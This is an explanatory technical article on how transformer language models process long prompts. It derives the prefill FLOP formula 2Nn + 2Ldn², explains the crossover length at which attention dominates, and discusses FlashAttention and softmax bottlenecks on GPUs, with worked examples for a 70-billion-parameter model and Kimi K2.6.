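# The compute cost of long prompts: quadratic attention and what shortening the input saves

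## How a language model reads a prompt and writes an answer

A large language model is a neural network that continues a given text, called the prompt. In a chatbot or coding assistant, the prompt contains the user's question and any instructions, documents and earlier conversation the software attaches, and the continuation is the answer. Prompts can now be very long. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of Chinese models, gives a limit of one million tokens (the word fragments that models process), and the model card for Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* gives about the same limit.

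The model must process the whole prompt before it produces the first word of the answer, and the computation for one part of this processing, called attention, grows with the square of the prompt's length. This makes it appealing to shorten the prompt by cutting sentences, summarising documents or replacing text with something denser. How much computation this saves depends on which parts of the work shrink with the prompt.

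For example, someone might paste a 100,000-token report into a chat window, ask what it concludes, and get a single paragraph back.

### From text to vectors

A tokenizer, a small program that runs before the model, cuts the text into tokens. A common word is often one token, while a rare word may split into several. In English prose, a token averages roughly three quarters of a word. The report is therefore about 75,000 words long, the length of a novel, and a 150-word answer takes about 200 tokens. The ratio is different for computer code, numbers and many other languages, which is one reason engineers measure length in tokens rather than words.

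Each token has an identifying number, which the model uses to look up one row of a large table called the embedding table. The row is a vector, a list of numbers that represents the token inside the model. In today's large models, the list has several thousand numbers. Because the row is the same wherever the token occurs, the model also needs information about position to distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog".

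The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Most large language models use the transformer, a design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. Each transformer layer takes in one vector per token and outputs the same number, so 100,000 vectors enter the first layer and 100,000 leave the last. The original transformer had two stacks of six layers, one for the source sentence and one for the translation. Kimi K3 has a single stack of 93 layers.

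### Inside a layer

Much of the computation in a layer handles each token separately. The feed-forward network, for example, multiplies the token's vector by a large matrix of weights, which are numbers learned in training. It then applies a simple function to the result (the original design set negative numbers to zero) and multiplies by a second matrix to return the vector to its previous size. Vaswani and colleagues write that the network is applied to each position "separately and identically". It therefore does the same amount of computation for the 90,000th token of the report as for the fifth, however long the prompt is.

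Attention lets one token affect another, so the model can connect a pronoun on page 80 with a name on page 79. Three more weight matrices turn each token's vector into three new vectors, called the query, the key and the value. The query and key are used only for matching tokens, and the value carries the content. Suppose the report contains the sentence "The board rejected the merger because it would have raised debt." To update the token "it", the model compares that token's query with the key of each earlier token by multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding up the products, which gives a score. The softmax function converts the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the model then adds together the tokens' values in proportion to those weights. If training has made the query of "it" resemble the key of "merger", the value of "merger" makes up most of the result.

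A layer does this several times in parallel, with different matrices each time, and each copy is called a head. The original transformer had eight heads per layer, each working with vectors of 64 numbers. Vaswani and colleagues found heads whose patterns seemed to follow the grammar and meaning of a sentence, but the design doesn't require a head to do anything a person could name. The attention width is the number of heads times the dimension of each, or 512 in the original transformer. The token vectors in that model also had a length of 512, but the two can differ. *KITE* (2026) describes a model in which some layers have 24 heads and others have 40, all with a dimension of 128, so the attention widths are 3,072 and 5,120.

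Language models also apply a mask, which restricts each token to drawing on itself and earlier tokens. The first token of the report can therefore draw only on itself, while the last can draw on nearly 100,000 others. In full attention, the model compares each token's query with the keys of all earlier tokens, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the prompt's length. Several recent models, including DeepSeek-V4, replace full attention in many or all of their layers with designs that require less computation.

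In each layer, only comparing queries with keys and computing the weighted sums of values take more compute per token as the number of earlier tokens grows. The matrices that produce the queries, keys and values are also part of attention, but the model applies them to each token separately, as it does the feed-forward matrices.

### Prefill and the KV cache

After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for each token in its vocabulary, which has about 160,000 tokens in Kimi K3. The software picks one of these tokens, often partly at random, as the first token of the answer. The pass over the prompt that leads up to this point is called prefill. *Efficiently Scaling Transformer Inference* (Pope, Douglas and colleagues, 2022) uses "prefill" for the time a system spends on the input tokens and "decode" for the time it spends producing output.

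Prefill handles all input tokens in parallel. This may look impossible at first, since token 500 draws on token 499, which draws on token 498. But within any one layer token 500 needs only the vectors with which the earlier tokens entered that layer, and the layer below has already delivered all of those. The hardware has to take the layers in order, yet inside a layer it can work on the whole report at once. (Servers often split a very long prompt into chunks and process them one after another, which leaves the work parallel within each chunk.)

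After prefill, according to the online book *Framing LLM Inference*, the system holds the prediction at the last position and the KV cache. The prediction gives the first output token. The cache stores the keys and values that every layer computed for every input token.

The system computes each token's keys and values once and stores them for reuse. When the model writes the second token of its answer, the first output token joins the end of the text, and its query needs the keys and values of the entire report. Without stored keys and values, the system would have to run all 100,001 tokens through the model again, then 100,002, and so on through the paragraph. "Nobody does that," the research institute imec remarks in *What is your GPU*, because the processors would spend their time repeating the same computations on the same input. The stored keys and values stay correct however long the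 answer grows, because the mask makes the vectors for token 500, for example, depend only on tokens 1 to 500. The system doesn't need to keep old queries, since the model uses each query only when it processes that query's own token.

*Tutti* (2026), a paper on storing these caches on disk drives, describes caching as "trading memory for compute". The cache grows with every token of the prompt, and Pope and colleagues note that it must stay in memory throughout decoding.

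### Decoding and the wait for the first token

In each pass of the decoding loop, the model runs the newest token through all its layers, using the token's queries to read the cache and adding its keys and values to it, and then predicts the next token. For an answer of 200 tokens, prefill supplies the first and the loop runs 199 times. These passes cannot run in parallel, as the computations in prefill do, because each pass needs the token produced by the one before. Training avoids this problem because the whole text exists beforehand. Shazeer (2019) drew this contrast in *Fast Transformer Decoding* and attributed slow generation to reloading the keys and values from memory for every new token. Decoding is usually limited by how fast data moves from memory (bandwidth-bound), while prefill is usually limited by the speed of arithmetic (compute-bound).

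A user experiences the two phases as two kinds of waiting. Time to first token (TTFT) runs from the sending of the request to the arrival of the first output token. *VPP* (2026), a paper on faster prefill, calls the delay between each token and the next inter-token latency. Some engineers equate TTFT with prefill. Gschwind, in *AI*, an article on the economics of running models, writes that the time for processing the prompt "defines" TTFT. *InferScale* (2026) calls prefill a major component, which is more accurate because a request may also wait in a queue behind other requests and has to travel over a network. With a prompt of 100,000 tokens, prefill is normally the largest part of TTFT, but with a short prompt on a busy server it may not be.

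Some models reason before they answer. Kimi K3 always does, according to its model card, and it generates its reasoning as ordinary output tokens in the same loop. The first token to arrive may then belong to the reasoning, well before the paragraph starts, and the 200 tokens the user wanted may be a small part of what the model generates.

### FLOPs and active parameters

Work is usually measured in FLOPs, or floating-point operations. Each FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. FLOP/s is a speed, the number of operations a chip performs each second. Pope and colleagues, like many engineers, write the speed as FLOPS, which is easy to mistake for the count, FLOPs.

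The number of operations a token requires depends largely on how many weights, or parameters, the model applies to it. A dense model applies practically all of them, but many of the largest models are mixtures of experts, which apply only a small share. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) explains that each layer in this design has many feed-forward networks, called experts, instead of one. A small component called the router uses the token's vector to compute a score for every expert. The layer runs only the few experts with the highest scores and adds their outputs, weighted by those scores. Kimi K3 has 896 experts in such a layer and selects 16 of them for each token, in addition to two shared experts. It uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters per token, a little under 4 percent. The larger of the DeepSeek-V4 models uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion.

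The active parameters are those used to process one token. Because the router selects experts separately for each token, processing a report of 100,000 tokens will use a great many experts, and the system cannot predict which ones. Mixture-of-experts models therefore reduce arithmetic without a matching reduction in storage. *Tying the Loop* (2026) notes that all the parameters must still be held in memory.

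Published counts of active parameters do not all follow the same rule. *KITE* leaves out the embedding table because the model only looks up one row for each token, rather than multiplying by the whole table. It also leaves out the output matrix, which turns a final vector into probabilities. The model does multiply by this matrix, but in prefill it needs the result only at the last position. Whether a count includes these two parts makes little difference for a very large model but can matter for a small one with a big vocabulary.

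### Symbols and kinds of cost

Six quantities are enough to describe most of what a request costs.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| n | Input tokens: the whole prompt, including the question and any instructions | 100,000 for the report |
| m | Output tokens, including any reasoning | 200 for the paragraph alone |
| N | Active parameters | 104 billion in Kimi K3 |
| L | Layers | 93 in Kimi K3 |
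| d | Attention width: heads times dimension per head | 8 × 64 = 512 in the original transformer |
| r | Compression ratio: original input length divided by compressed length | 4 if 100,000 tokens become 25,000 |

Large compression ratios can be misleading because raising them further removes little more text. A ratio of r = 4 removes three quarters of the tokens, and doubling it to 8 removes only another eighth of the original.

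A saving can be measured in operations, seconds, memory or money. Reducing one does not always reduce the others, and some methods reduce one by increasing another. The KV cache, for example, uses memory to avoid operations. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) describes another example, multi-head latent attention, which stores keys and values in a condensed form. During decoding, this adds arithmetic but greatly reduces the data that the chips have to move. Data movement limits the speed of decoding, so the change saves time. Pope and colleagues describe a trade-off between time and money. A server that works on fewer requests at a time can answer each of them sooner, but it uses its chips less fully, so every token costs more to produce.

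A customer's bill and the provider's computing costs can change by different amounts. Moonshot AI's launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), lists three flat rates per token: the lowest for input already in the server's cache, a higher one for uncached input, and the highest for output. Halving an uncached prompt halves the input charge, even though the operations in prefill fall by more than half in a model with full attention. The output charge changes only if the answer's length changes.

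## Counting the operations in prefill

Nearly all the arithmetic in prefill comes from multiplying by the weight matrices and from the part of attention that compares tokens and mixes their values. A usable estimate of both requires only the input length n, the number of active parameters N, the number of layers L and the attention width d.

### Two operations per weight

A matrix that turns a vector of three numbers into a vector of two has six weights. For each output, the model multiplies each input by a separate weight and adds the product to a running total that starts at zero. This takes six multiplications and six additions, or two FLOPs per weight, and the ratio is the same for a matrix of any size.

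A model with N active parameters therefore uses about 2N FLOPs per token, or 2Nn for a prompt of n tokens. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025), which compares transformers with xLSTM, applies the same per-token count for this part of a transformer to training, prefill and generation.

The online article *How fast can an LLM go?* analyzes a dense model with the architecture of Meta's Llama 3. The model has 69.3 billion parameters, excluding the embedding table, with 80 layers and an attention width of 8,192. Its weight matrices require about 139 billion FLOPs per token, or 13.9 quadrillion for the 100,000-token report from the previous section (a quadrillion is a one followed by fifteen zeros).

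These counts leave out many small operations. *Trajectory-Level Speculation with Semantic Verification for Tool-Using Agents* (2026), for example, ignores normalisation (which keeps the numbers in each vector in a manageable range), the softmax function and the step that marks each token's position. *ForgeTrain* (2026), a paper on software for training models, calls the FLOPs in such steps negligible but notes they still take measurable time.

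### Counting the pairs

For attention, we count pairs of one token's query and one token's key. For example, the prompt "The board rejected the merger" has five tokens if each word is one token. The mask lets each token draw only on itself and earlier tokens.

| Token with the query | Tokens it can draw on | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| The | The | 1 |
| board | The, board | 2 |
| rejected | The, board, rejected | 3 |
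| the | The, board, rejected, the | 4 |
| merger | The, board, rejected, the, merger | 5 |

The total is 15 pairs. Without the mask, each of the five tokens could attend to all five, making 25 pairs. The mask removes the ten pairs in which a token would attend to a later one.

A prompt of n tokens has n(n + 1)/2 backward-looking pairs. *Reviser* (2026), a paper on a model that edits text by moving a cursor, uses the same expression in its count. This is 60 percent of all n² pairs for five tokens and 50.5 percent for 100. For 100,000 tokens, it is so close to half that n²/2 is accurate enough.

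Each pair takes the same amount of computation wherever it falls in the prompt. If a head works with vectors of 128 numbers, comparing a query with a key takes 128 multiplications and about as many additions, or 256 FLOPs. Mixing in the value takes another 256, because the model multiplies each of the value's 128 numbers by the attention weight and adds the result to a running total. Across all heads in a layer, each of these two steps takes 2d FLOPs, so a pair takes 4d FLOPs per layer and 4Ld in the whole model, which is about 2.6 million in the 70-billion-parameter example.

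*Self-Attention at Constant Cost per Token via Symmetry-Aware Taylor Approximation* (2026) reaches almost the same figure for a single head. For each pair, it counts two FLOPs per number in the key, two per number in the value, and three more. With vectors of 128 numbers, the extra three add 0.6 percent.

Multiplying 4Ld by all n² pairs gives 4Ldn². Multiplying it by the n²/2 pairs that the mask allows gives 2Ldn².

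The number of pairs is the same whether the system processes the prompt all at once, in chunks, or one token at a time. *Reviser* points out that generating n tokens one at a time with a KV cache takes as many attention operations as reading n tokens in parallel. Parallel processing makes prefill faster per token but doesn't reduce the arithmetic.

### The formula and the crossover length

Adding the two parts gives the estimate for the whole of prefill:

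Prefill FLOPs ≈ 2Nn + 2Ldn²

The crossover length, n*, is the prompt length at which the two parts are equal. Setting 2Nn equal to 2Ldn² and dividing both sides by 2n leaves N = Ldn, so

n* = N/(Ld)

Dividing both parts of the formula by 2Ldn turns the weight-matrix part into n* and the attention part into n, so attention's share of the total is n/(n + n*). That share is one eleventh for a prompt a tenth as long as n* and one half for a prompt of length n*.

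For the 70-billion-parameter model, n* is 69.3 billion divided by 80 × 8,192, or about 106,000 tokens. The 100,000-token report is slightly shorter than that, so attention accounts for 49 percent of its prefill FLOPs. The table covers other lengths, with FLOPs in quadrillions.

| Input tokens | Weight matrices | Attention | Attention's share | Cost after doubling the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
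| 8,000 | 1.1 | 0.08 | 7% | 2.1 times |
| 32,000 | 4.4 | 1.3 | 23% | 2.5 times |
| 128,000 | 17.7 | 21.5 | 55% | 3.1 times |
| 1,000,000 | 139 | 1,311 | 90% | 3.8 times |

As the last column shows, doubling a prompt less than quadruples the number of operations, contrary to a common claim. The operations in attention quadruple, but those in the weight matrices only double. The total therefore grows by a factor of 2 × (1 + s), where s is attention's share before the doubling. This factor is close to 2 at 8,000 tokens and exactly 3 at the crossover length. It approaches 4 for extremely long prompts but never reaches it. A prompt of 128,000 tokens is 16 times as long as one of 8,000 and, by this formula, takes about 33 times as many operations, compared with 256 times if growth were purely quadratic.

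Attention stays a small share of the total for so long because each pair takes few operations. Passing one token through the weight matrices takes as many operations as about 53,000 pairs. The first token of the report has only one pair, so practically all of its operations are in the weight matrices. The token at position 53,000 takes as many operations for attention as for the weight matrices, and the last token takes nearly three times as many in total as the first. Position 53,000 is half of n* because the crossover length describes a whole prompt, in which the average token attends to only half the text.

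These are all operation counts. The two parts may still take different amounts of time at n*, because chips can run them at different speeds.

### Where the rule came from

The 2N rule and its correction for attention go back to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). The researchers studied how a model's prediction error falls as developers increase its size, training data and computation, and they needed a quick way to estimate the computation for many training runs. They estimated one token's pass through the model as 2N plus twice the product of the number of layers, the context length and the width, which is the formula above divided by n.

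"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" then dropped the attention term. A training step also includes a backward pass, which works out how to adjust the weights and takes about twice as much compute as the forward pass, bringing the total to 6N operations per training token. Engineers still estimate total training compute as 6ND, where D is the number of training tokens.

The omission was reasonable for most of the models in the study. In the standard design of the time, the attention width equals the length of the token vector, and the feed-forward network is four times as wide. Each layer then has 4d² weights in its attention matrices and 8d² in its feed-forward network, so N is 12Ld² and the crossover length n* = N/(Ld) is 12d. Kaplan and colleagues trained mostly on passages of 1,024 tokens. A model with 48 layers and a width of 1,600 has about 1.5 billion parameters and a crossover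 length of 19,200 tokens. At 1,024 tokens, attention accounts for 5 percent of its operations.

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" calls the attention term "a relatively small fraction" of the total when the width exceeds one twelfth of the context length. But at that limit, the context length equals n* and attention makes up half of the FLOPs. Omitting the term was justified because most of the paper's models were far wider than the limit. An exception is one of the smallest shapes it mentions, with two layers and a width of 128. Its crossover length is only 1,536 tokens, so attention would take 40 percent of the total at the paper's usual context length.

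*Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), a study of training small models to imitate larger ones, measures the error of the 2N estimate at a context length of 4,096 tokens. The estimate falls 40 percent short of a detailed operation count for a model with 103 million parameters and 11 percent short for one with 4.3 billion. In the smaller model, about half of the gap comes from attention and the other half from the output matrix, which training applies at every position. Adding estimates for both reduces the smaller model's error to 0.4 percent.

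*ForgeTrain* adds up the operations for each component instead of using the 6ND shortcut, on the grounds that 6ND omits attention and miscounts the operations for the output matrix and for models whose attention heads share keys. Its attention term is the same as the one in Kaplan and colleagues.

### Why published counts differ by a factor of two

Some papers give the attention term as 2Ldn² and others as 4Ldn², usually because the larger count includes the pairs that the mask rules out.

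*FlashAttention-2* (2023), which describes a program for computing attention on graphics chips, counts all n² pairs. Its formula is for training, which takes three times as many operations as a forward pass alone, so dividing by three gives 2Nn + 4Ldn² for the forward pass. The paper notes that one could halve the attention term, because the program needs to compute only about half of the pairs, but uses the larger figure for consistency with earlier work. Its successor, *FlashAttention-3* (2024), halves the count when the mask applies.

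This difference in counting is older than these programs. *Distillation Scaling Laws* compares formulas from several influential papers and finds that the 2020 formula from Kaplan and colleagues matches a count of backward-looking pairs, while later ones from Narayanan and colleagues and from Hoffmann and colleagues match a count of all pairs. The 2020 match may be partly coincidence, because Kaplan and colleagues give attention a single entry and do not separate comparing from mixing. Counting both steps over half the pairs would give the same number as counting only one step over all of them.

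The larger count, 4Ldn², is correct for a program that computes the forbidden scores and then discards them. A well-written program skips nearly all of them, so 2Ldn² is closer to the work chips do. *Distillation Scaling Laws* uses 2Ldn² because it reflects best practice. The choice matters most for long prompts. With the larger count, the crossover length of the 70-billion-parameter model drops from 106,000 tokens to 53,000, and attention's share at 128,000 tokens rises from 55 to 71 percent. *How fast can an LLM go?* also uses the larger count, but for a prompt of 1,024 tokens, where attention's share rises only from about 1 percent to 1.9 percent.

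Formulas for the cost per token can conceal the same factor in the words "context length". The last token of a prompt has n keys to compare with, but the average token has (n + 1)/2, the figure that *MassAlloc Attention* (2026) uses when it adds up the work in full attention. Epoch AI gives the attention cost per token as

2 × (key dimension + value dimension) × context length × heads × layers

When keys and values have the same dimension, this equals 4Ld times the context length. Multiplying by n tokens gives 2Ldn² if the context length is the average and 4Ldn² if it is the final length. Epoch AI does not specify which length it means for prefill. The per-token formulas in *ForgeTrain* and in Kaplan and colleagues start with 2Ld because they already include the halving, so they need the full length. Entering the average would halve the operation count twice.

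Some papers, such as *Reviser*, count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation. This halves both the attention term and the weight-matrix term, so the crossover length and attention's share of the total do not change. A paper that counts N operations per token for the weight matrices, instead of 2N, is using this convention.

### What moves the crossover

The value of n*, N/(Ld), is the number of active parameters per layer for each unit of attention width. In standard dense models, it depends mostly on the width. The rule n* = 12d gives about 98,000 tokens for a width of 8,192, fairly close to the 106,000 calculated from the 70-billion-parameter model's actual parameter count.

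Mixture-of-experts models do not follow this rule, because running only a few experts per token reduces N but does not change L or d. *Trajectory-Level Speculation with Semantic Verification for Tool-Using Agents* therefore includes only the selected experts in its FLOP count. It also does not multiply the FLOPs by the number of chips serving the model, because splitting the work across more chips does not increase the total.

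If the 70-billion-parameter model had the same attention but a quarter of the active parameters, its crossover length would be about 26,000 tokens, and attention's share at 32,000 tokens would rise from 23 to 55 percent. Attention would take as many operations as before, and its share would rise only because the rest of the model took fewer. The total for that prompt would fall by more than half, so a short crossover length can be a sign of an efficient model.

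Sharing keys and values among heads has much less effect on the count. In the 70-billion-parameter example, 64 heads have their own queries, but they share eight sets of keys and values, with eight heads to each set. This reduces the KV cache to one eighth of its unshared size. The number of comparisons stays the same, because each of the 64 queries still needs its own score for every earlier token, even where eight of them use the same key. *Sim-FA* (2026), a paper on simulating attention programs, multiplies the number of key-value heads by the number of queries that share each one, which gives the number of query heads. The attention width d in the formula must therefore come from the query heads. Using the eight key-value heads instead would make the operation count for attention eight times too low.

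Sharing keys and values between heads indirectly lowers the crossover n* a little, because the matrices that produce them are smaller, which reduces N. Giving all 64 heads in the example their own keys and values, with nothing else changed, would add about 9.4 billion parameters and raise n* from 106,000 to about 120,000 tokens. However, designers can use the parameters saved by sharing elsewhere in the model.

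The formula assumes full attention in every layer. Layers with sparse or linear attention need a different count.

### A second example: Kimi K2.6

Kimi K2.6, a predecessor of Kimi K3, is a mixture-of-experts model that still uses full attention. Its model card, *Kimi K2.6*, lists one trillion parameters in total, 32 billion active parameters, 61 layers and 64 attention heads. It also lists an "attention hidden dimension" of 7,168, which is the length of the token vector, not d. In the configuration Moonshot AI published with the model, each head has a value of 128 numbers and a key with 128 numbers for content and 64 for position. Leaving out the position numbers, d is 64 heads × 128 numbers, or 8,192, the same as in the 70-billion-parameter model.

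K2.6 stores its keys and values in a condensed form called multi-head latent attention. Epoch AI explains that a system typically expands them to full size during prefill, before comparing them with the queries, so the operation count here uses the full dimensions.

By Epoch AI's formula, each pair takes 2 × (128 + 128) × 64 × 61, or about 2.0 million, FLOPs. The weight matrices take 64 billion FLOPs per token, as many as 32,000 pairs. The average token has 32,000 pairs in a 64,000-token prompt, so n* is 64,000 tokens. Dividing 32 billion by 61 × 8,192 gives the same result.

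K2.6 has fewer layers than the 70-billion-parameter model and needs fewer operations for each pair of tokens. Its crossover still comes about 40 percent earlier, because its weight matrices need less than half as many operations per token, and this outweighs the saving in attention. A model with the same attention that used all one trillion parameters for every token would have a crossover length of about two million tokens, far beyond the 256,000 that K2.6 accepts.

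Epoch AI omits the position numbers for simplicity. Including them makes each key 50% longer and raises the compute per pair to 2.5 million FLOPs, which moves the crossover to about 51,000 tokens.

| Input tokens | Attention's share, position numbers omitted | Attention's share, position numbers included |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 11% | 14% |
| 32,000 | 33% | 38% |
| 128,000 | 67% | 71% |
| 256,000 | 80% | 83% |

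The rounded figure of 32 billion active parameters introduces a smaller error. The matrices in the published configuration, excluding the embedding table and the output matrix, add up to about 30.5 billion parameters. With that count, and with the position numbers left out, the crossover length is 61,000 tokens.

The definition of "context length" in Epoch AI's formula matters more as prompts get longer. Using the final length instead of the average raises the estimated prefill total for K2.6 by 11 percent at 8,000 tokens and by about two thirds at 128,000.

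## From operations to waiting time

Dividing a FLOP count by a chip's top speed gives the shortest possible time for the work. Processing the 100,000-token report in the 70-billion-parameter model takes about 27 quadrillion FLOPs, by the formula in the previous section. Two NVIDIA H100s, graphics chips common in data centres, can together perform 3.96 quadrillion FLOPs per second on 8-bit numbers, so prefill takes at least 6.8 seconds.

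Real servers are slower than this theoretical limit. *How fast can an LLM go?* compares such limits with benchmark results, and most of the systems reach 20 to 50 percent of their limit, partly because requests queue and chips spend time exchanging data. At those rates, the report would take 14 to 34 seconds.

The division also assumes that arithmetic is the slowest part of the work. Sometimes moving data takes longer.

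### Operations per byte

A graphics chip moves data from its main memory to its arithmetic units while calculating with the data that have already arrived, so the slower of the two processes determines the time. Each second, an H100 can perform 1,979 trillion 8-bit FLOPs and move 3.35 trillion bytes, so it can do 591 FLOPs in the time it takes to move one byte.

A task's arithmetic intensity is the number of FLOPs it performs per byte moved. On an H100, a task is compute-bound if its intensity is above 591 and bandwidth-bound if it is below that. In a bandwidth-bound task, the arithmetic units sit idle until data arrives.

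At 8-bit precision, each weight takes one byte, and the model performs two FLOPs with it for every token. A chip that loads a weight once and uses it for B tokens therefore performs 2B FLOPs per byte. Setting 2B equal to 591 gives a threshold of about 295 tokens. At 16-bit precision, each weight takes two bytes, but the chip also calculates half as fast, so the threshold is the same.

This derivation ignores the token vectors, which also have to move. For a square matrix 8,192 numbers wide, including them raises the threshold to about 318 tokens. The model's size hardly affects the threshold, because a larger matrix increases FLOPs and bytes in the same proportion.

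A long prompt is far above the threshold. Two H100s take about 10 milliseconds to load all the weights of the 70-billion-parameter model, but at least 3.5 seconds to multiply them by the report's 100,000 token vectors. During decoding, the chips may load the same weights to process a single token, which needs only 0.035 milliseconds of arithmetic.

Schreiber points out in *Inference Performance from First Principles* that mixture-of-experts models need more tokens to become compute-bound, because each expert processes only the tokens the router sends it. Kimi K3 selects 16 of 896 experts for each token, so the average expert receives one token in 56. On H100s at 8-bit precision, the layer would have to process about 16,500 tokens together for a typical expert to receive the 295 it needs to become compute-bound. The report is long enough for that, but a chunk of a few thousand tokens is not.

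### Computing attention in tiles

The part of attention that compares tokens has no weights to load, but it produces a large intermediate table with one score for every pair of tokens. For the 100,000-token report, the full table for one head has 10 billion entries, or 20 gigabytes at 16 bits each. The 70-billion-parameter model needs 5,120 such tables across all its layers.

Older programs wrote this table to main memory, read it back to apply the softmax function, wrote out the resulting weights and read those back to mix the values. With heads of 128 numbers, these four transfers move 8 bytes for every 512 FLOPs, an intensity of 64 FLOPs per byte. An H100 working with 16-bit numbers needs an intensity of 295 to keep its arithmetic units busy, so such a program would spend most of its time waiting for memory.

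Dao, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *FlashAttention*, found a way to avoid storing the table. Graphics chips have a small amount of fast memory next to their arithmetic units. On the A100, the chip before the H100, it is about ten times as fast as main memory but holds only 192 kilobytes per processor. FlashAttention divides the table into tiles that fit into this space. Current versions work roughly as follows:

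1. Load the queries of, for example, 128 consecutive tokens and keep them on the chip.
2. Load the keys and values of the first 128 tokens and compute the 128 × 128 scores.
3. Turn the scores into provisional weights, and use them to start a running sum of the weights and a running mix of the values for each query.
4. Discard the scores, load the next 128 keys and values, and add their contributions to the running results.
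5. After the last tile, divide each query's mix by its sum of weights and write the result to main memory.

Softmax makes this difficult because each final weight depends on all the scores in a row, and the program sees only one tile at a time. It solves the problem by correcting its earlier results as it goes. Each provisional weight is 2 raised to the power of the token's score minus the largest score so far. (Programs often use powers of 2 because chips compute them easily, and they rescale the scores so that the result is the same.)

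Suppose a query has scores of 3 and 1 in the first tile and 5 in the next. After the first tile, the provisional weights are 1 and 1/4, which add up to 1.25. The 5 then becomes the largest score, so the program multiplies its running results by 2 to the power of 3 − 5, or 1/4, and adds a weight of 1 for the new token. The sum is now 1.3125, the same as if the program had processed all three scores at once.

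Dao and colleagues timed FlashAttention on an A100 with a GPT-2 model and passages of 1,024 tokens. Traffic to and from main memory fell from 40.3 to 4.4 gigabytes, and running time fell from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds. FLOPs rose by 13 percent because the test included the backward pass used in training, where FlashAttention recomputes scores instead of storing them. Prefill has no backward pass, so it avoids this extra work.

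FlashAttention doesn't change the squared FLOP count, because it still compares every query with every earlier key. The additional memory it needs grows only in proportion to the prompt's length. Memory traffic still has a squared part, because the chip must load all the earlier keys and values again for each group of queries, but it does much more arithmetic with each byte it loads. *AVO* (2026), a paper on automated search for faster programs, describes the result as a shift from a memory bottleneck to a compute bottleneck.

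### Why attention takes longer than its FLOPs suggest

Chips often perform attention's FLOPs more slowly than those of the weight matrices. If attention runs at half the speed, attention and the weight matrices take equal time during prefill at half the crossover length n*.

One reason is numerical precision. A system can use 8-bit numbers to multiply by the weight matrices and 16-bit numbers to compute attention, and an H100 is half as fast with 16-bit numbers. *FlashAttention-3* reports up to 740 trillion FLOP/s for 16-bit attention on this chip. Schreiber gives about 1,550 trillion for 8-bit multiplication with DeepGEMM, a matrix multiplication library. At those speeds, attention takes as long as the weight multiplications in the 70-billion-parameter model at about 50,000 tokens instead of 106,000, even though it accounts for only 32 percent of the FLOPs at 50,000 tokens.

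Softmax also slows attention down. It needs one exponential for every pair of tokens in every head. The FLOP formula leaves out these exponentials because, with heads of 128 numbers, attention performs 512 matrix FLOPs for each one. But chips compute exponentials on separate, much slower circuits. An H100 can perform 989 trillion 16-bit matrix FLOPs per second but only 3.9 trillion exponentials, so the exponentials take about half as long as the matrix arithmetic in attention.

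NVIDIA's next generation of GPUs made the imbalance worse. Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues (2026) analyze the B200 in *FlashAttention-4*. Each of its processors can perform 8,192 matrix FLOPs per clock cycle, twice as many as the H100's, but still only 16 exponentials. A tile of 128 queries and 128 keys takes 1,024 cycles for the matrix arithmetic and another 1,024 for the exponentials, so doing one after the other would take twice as long as fully overlapping them.

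FlashAttention-4 instead works on two tiles at once, so the chip can multiply matrices for one while it computes exponentials for the other. It also calculates 10 to 25 percent of the exponentials in each row with a polynomial on other arithmetic units, according to *Approximating Softmax in Pretrained LLMs* (2026). When the largest score rises only slightly, the program skips the correction to its running results and accounts for the difference at the end. Zadouri and colleagues report speeds of up to 1,613 trillion FLOP/s, or 71 percent of the chip's maximum.

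Computing attention with lower-precision numbers speeds up the matrix arithmetic but not the exponentials. The table shows how long the exponentials take relative to the matrix arithmetic for heads of 128 numbers. The H100 speeds are those given above, and the figures for two newer chips come from *Fused-Softmax for efficient quantized attention* (Wu, Korhonen and Carabano Bravo, 2026).

| Chip | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
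|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 | 0.5 | 1.0 | not supported |
| NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra | 0.5 | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| AMD MI355X | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

To compute softmax, the program has to calculate exponentials, but also find the largest score, subtract it, add up the weights and convert them to a smaller format. Wu and colleagues at AMD estimate that on the MI355X, all these steps take 2.25 times as long as the 4-bit matrix arithmetic. Their own program approximates softmax and moves most of it to the matrix units, which makes 4-bit attention 3.2 times as fast as 16-bit attention. They tested the effect on quality with a model that generates video, so the quality results may not carry over to long documents. *Hardware-Aware FP4 FlashAttention-4* (2026) reports a speed-up of at most 2.13 times for 4-bit attention on NVIDIA chips.

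The problem also exists on phones. *How Far Are We From On-Device VLM Inference?* (2026) measures FlashAttention on the Hexagon v79, a mobile processor, and finds that softmax takes most of the time during prefill, especially for longer inputs. The unit that computes softmax on this processor has no built-in instruction for exponentials.

Every pair of tokens needs its own exponentials, so these delays also grow with the square of the prompt's length. The squared term therefore accounts for a larger share of the time than of the FLOPs, but the formula has the same form.

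### Checking the formula against measured times

In *Token Sparse Attention*, Jo, Kang and colleagues (2026) propose a way to skip some of the work in attention. For comparison, they timed ordinary prefill with FlashAttention on a single A100. It took 0.68 seconds for 8K tokens and 31.04 seconds for 128K, about 46 times as long for 16 times the input.

The model behind these times is almost certainly Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one of two models in their experiments, although they do not name it next to the times. Their method speeds up prefill by a factor of 1.27 in this test, the same factor they report for the Llama model elsewhere in the paper. The other model, Mistral-Nemo-12B-Instruct, would have needed about 95 percent of the A100's maximum speed to finish the shorter prompt in 0.68 seconds, which is implausible.

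The Llama model has 32 layers, an attention width of 4,096 and about 7.0 billion parameters outside the embedding table and output matrix, so its crossover length is about 53,000 tokens. The formula predicts that the longer prompt takes 48 times as many FLOPs as the shorter one. The measured factor of 46 is within 5 percent of this prediction and far below the 256 of purely quadratic growth. If the formula counted the pairs that the mask rules out, it would predict a factor of about 72, so the measurement also supports the smaller count, 2Ldn².

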